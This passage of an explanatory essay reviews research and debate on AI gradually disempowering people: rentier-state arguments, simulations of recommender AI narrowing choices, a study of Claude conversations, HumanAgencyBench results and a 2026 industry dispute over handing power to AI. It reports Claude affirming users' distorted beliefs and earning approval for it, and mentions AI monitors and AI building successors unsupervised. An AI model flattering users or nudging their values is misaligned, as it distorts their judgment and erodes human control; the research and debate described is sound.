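The best historical evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states have less need to be responsive to their people. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's sudden wealth if they are in place beforehand, though it isn't a full test because most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes.

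Governments also look after pensioners, who no longer work. This is only partly reassuring, because pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to retire one day. Nobody knows how a state would treat its citizens if hardly any of them had ever been economically useful.

A more basic objection is that machines have replaced workers for centuries, and people have found new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complicated ones, whereas AI could take the new jobs too. The whole argument depends on this last claim, because institutions would still need people if they remained better at a large share of valuable work, or if customers insisted on human nurses and teachers.

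People might notice the change and use the law to stop it, but the economy and culture can also influence the state. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to shape policy and public attitudes. Rules that keep people in charge would also cost money, and the more they cost, the more reason companies would have to evade them. A country that enforced such rules alone might fall behind countries that didn't.

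People could try to keep their influence by owning the AI companies. Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs.

If AI systems are obedient, people could also ask their own AI to defend their interests, which Kulveit and colleagues list as one possible remedy. A resident's AI could write an excellent case for better schools and might help residents organise and vote together, but it couldn't restore the government's former financial reason to agree.

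The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is, and the steps it describes are plausible but unproven. It says no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing this. Its more practical proposals include taxing AI revenue to support human work and tracking AI's share of GDP and of major company decisions. The tracking would at least show whether the process had started.

### When good advice narrows people's choices

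An obedient AI might also gradually reduce a single user's control. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that an intent-aligned AI, one that tries to do what its user wants, will tend to simplify what people want, because simple and predictable wants are easier to satisfy. People may not notice this, because the feeling of being in control comes largely from seeing an action turn out as expected and doesn't reveal where the intention behind the action came from.

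They therefore want AI to protect agency as a separate objective, alongside whatever task it has. They measure agency by adding up the goals open to a person:

*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₙ)

Here *f*(*g*) combines how much a goal would contribute to the person's well-being with how able they are to achieve it. A plain sum would let a big gain on one goal offset the loss of another. To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply a goal's value by a penalty factor, *ζ*, if that goal has become worse.

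The penalty fails when a goal disappears. Suppose the council has two possible sites worth 10 each, for a total of 20, and *ζ* is ½. An action that changes their values to 17 and 4 scores 17 + ½ × 4 = 19, so the AI should not take it. But an action that changes them to 21 and 0 scores 21 + ½ × 0 = 21, so the AI should take it. The formula penalises only the value a site has left, so there is no penalty for destroying a site completely. Subtracting a penalty for the value lost would work better.

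The paper's simulations don't depend on this formula. In the simplest, a person chooses at random among four actions, which give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100 with chances of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%. Each gives an average reward of 1, so none is better than the others. An AI watches 10,000 choices and keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Over ten runs, it rated the four actions best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, because lucky and unlucky streaks affect some of its estimates more than others. Even an honest AI with perfect information about past rewards will therefore rate some equally good actions above others.

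In a later simulation, random influences from the world raise or lower the value the person places on each of four actions at every step. Without an AI, the person keeps choosing all four. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends whichever action it thinks the person values most. Each recommendation also slightly raises the value the person places on that action, with 1/200 the effect of the random influences. After 10,000 steps, the person chooses one action almost every time.

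Such small nudges can matter because they don't cancel out. After 10,000 random steps of equal size, a value will typically be only about 100 steps from where it started. If 10,000 nudges of 1/200 of a step all favour the same action, they move it by 50 steps. As an action's value grows, the AI also has more reason to recommend it.

Giving the AI only the person's original values slowed the narrowing of choices but didn't stop it. A hard limit on how far the AI could change the value of an action preserved more of the choices.

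The simulation's most doubtful assumption is that people keep valuing something more each time an AI recommends it. Real people also get bored, or resent being told what to do. So the result shows that a small, steady influence could be enough to narrow people's choices, but not that any real AI has such an influence. Satisfaction would also be a poor warning sign, because the simulated person earned more reward with the AI than without it, all of it from the one action they had come to prefer.

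### What people ask chatbots to decide

Real conversations provide better evidence about what people hand over to AI. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

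They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might press them to put economic needs first when they care more about the wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

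Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as losing control. A navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation can still get where they want to go. Deferring to somebody else doesn't count either, unless it leads to one of the three problems.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, and looked separately for signs that it had happened, such as regret. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a check, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

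| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs of beliefs that had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions that went against the person's values | 0.018% |
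| Signs of distorted value judgments | None found |

These rates are low, but at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those about health. Software development made up about 40% of use, and less than 1% of those conversations had this potential.

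In most of the worrying conversations, Claude was doing what the user had asked. People asked it to confirm that someone was spying on them, judge whether their partner was abusive, or write the exact words to send to a former partner, and it did. Claude seldom invented false information. More often it agreed too readily with what the person already suspected, or claimed certainty about things nobody could know, such as another person's feelings.

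Some people sent messages Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. User ratings did not help identify the problem either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than average. A company that trained its AI to earn approval could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

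Such conversations also seem to have become more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and point out that the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

The study's counts of actual disempowerment are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But the study can't show how much of the harm Claude caused, because it has no comparison group of similar people who didn't use a chatbot. Some users already had suspicions about their partner, and a sympathetic friend might also have told them that their partner was a narcissist. The rates show only how often Claude took part in such conversations.

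### Testing whether AI supports people's agency

Another approach is to give many AI models the same requests and compare their answers. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future by acting in their environment. They tested 25 models, the newest from 2025, on six kinds of behaviour they think support human agency. For each behaviour, every model answered 500 messages written by an AI posing as a user, and OpenAI's o3 model marked each answer out of ten.

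| Behaviour | The user's message | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of an ordinary benefit like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Contains one false statement among many true ones | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
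| Encourage learning | Asks for help with a problem without being given the solution | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Invites the AI to be, for example, the user's boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The scores varied widely between companies. When users asked for a major decision, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. Anthropic had the highest overall score but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for keeping social boundaries, and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

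Following instructions helped with some of these behaviours and hurt with others. When a student wanted only guidance, the typical model failed because it explained the problem and then gave away the answer. Following the instruction would have supported the student's agency. But a model lost marks if it told someone whether to quit their job when asked. xAI's models did well on the four behaviours that mostly fit with following instructions, and worst on the two that most require pushing back.

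Since no real person took part, the test can't show whether any of this changes people's lives. It covers only single messages in English, while dependence on an AI may take months to develop. The marking scheme is also open to dispute. When 468 people marked a sample of 900 answers, o3's agreement with their average mark was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but individual markers' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

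Neither study tests whether AI advice narrows the range of choices people consider. To find out, researchers could ask people to list their options before and after consulting an AI, and compare their lists with those of people who thought about the same decision without one.

The disputed marks for life decisions also raise the harder question of whether an AI should refuse when someone tells it to decide for them, since refusing overrules that person's choice to delegate.

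### The dispute over handing power to AI

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that AI company executives were publicly pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's unnamed sources said that some employees associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believe people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human supervision of AI and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

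Amodei was blunter in his own reply, a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, where he calls government by AI "a terrible idea". Defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, he writes, and people should not trade self-determination for efficiency even if the promise is true. He separates this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks will often save lives. But he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new generations of AI without meaningful human supervision.

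His critics could point to earlier remarks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans. The February remark fits his distinction if he meant particular tasks, and the 2024 remark was a prediction rather than a recommendation. Still, giving people orders goes beyond carrying out a task such as driving a car.

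On the other side, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he called for technology that gives everyone greater agency and said this would probably require the whole industry to change course. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. All these companies compete, so each has a commercial reason to make the others look careless.

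Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made the most detailed case against a handover a month earlier. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which Ball adapted from a Harvard lecture and wrote in his own name, describes a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people can. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". If this happened everywhere, people would lose their leading role in the economy. Ball believes that many people in AI quietly expect this and that some welcome it.

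Ball's example complicates Amodei's distinction between tasks and government. A town council might never vote to let an AI govern, but it might let the AI draft the budget, then assess the bids for building work, then decide which complaints deserve a reply. Each of these is a task, like driving a car, and may be sensible to delegate by itself. After delegating enough of them, the councillors would do little except sign off on the AI's work. A rule against government by AI would need to limit how much a council delegates in total, as well as forbid it from handing over government outright.

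People who expect a handover also have a serious argument, which is that nobody has shown how to avoid one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Being Against Handoverism*, though he dislikes the idea of a handover. He thinks every alternative he has seen, apart from not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or unstable. One alternative, proposed by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, is to use well-behaved AI systems to monitor the others and keep dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world. Mowshowitz objects that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

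Humans could also remain in control of AI with only a few people holding that control. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* complains that Ball's remedies would restrict knowledge of AI to a handful of companies, presumably including his own. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* similarly complains that if AI is as transformative as Amodei believes, a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build it, but the companies have already made that decision for everyone else.

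### Can people take a decision back?

People who hand over a decision keep control of it in the long run if they can take it back. A council that lets an AI choose the hospital's suppliers for a year is in much the same position as one that leaves the job to a deputy. It has given up the individual choices and kept the power to decide who makes them, as Andrea did when she gave away the keys to her alcohol cupboard. But a legal right to take a decision back may be useless in practice.

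Taking back a power from an AI does not always undo what the AI did with it. If it allocates beds badly for a month, the council can stop it and allocate them differently. But if it chooses the hospital's site and the builders finish at North, the hospital will stay there even after the council takes back the power to choose sites. Decisions with lasting effects are therefore riskier to delegate, even for a day. Letting AI design its own successors is an extreme case, because the next system may be harder to understand or restrain than the one people agreed to trust.

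Taking over again also requires people who can do the work. In the example of the indispensable hospital AI, the staff forget how, but skills can disappear even before a handover. If students expect AI to run hospitals in ten years, few will train as hospital managers, and firms will stop paying for the training. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Even if the council keeps its own staff practised, it may find nobody to replace them when they retire.

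Competition can also prevent people from taking back control. Imagine three hospitals that depend on contracts from the same insurer. Each has costs of 90 with AI managers and would have costs of 100 with human managers. Any of them could legally return to human managers, but the first to do so would lose its contracts to the other two. They could go back only if all three agreed to, or if the insurer or a regulator required it. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon and thinks something like this is already happening. Roon writes that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that the organisations that have committed most fully to AI have been the most successful.

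Finally, people have to notice that they should take the decision back, and still want to. To notice, the council needs a source of information other than the AI, such as patients' complaints or an outside auditor. Even with that information, it may not act. Many of Claude's users approved of the conversations that put their judgment most at risk, and the councillors who have come to care mainly about running costs would see no reason to stop using the AI that persuaded them.

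To make these problems easier to manage, the council could have the AI's authority expire every year unless members voted to renew it, so that doing nothing would return the decision to people. This would achieve little if they renewed it each time without reviewing how the AI had done. It would be better to take the decision back for a week now and then, while the council could still recover from a failure. If the week went badly, the council would learn that the handover was becoming permanent, and could train or hire people in time to prevent that.

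A council might also decide, with full information, to hand the hospital over to an AI for good. The council would control that decision, and perhaps the hospital would be better off. But twenty years later, residents would have no more say in how the hospital ran than if the AI had seized it.
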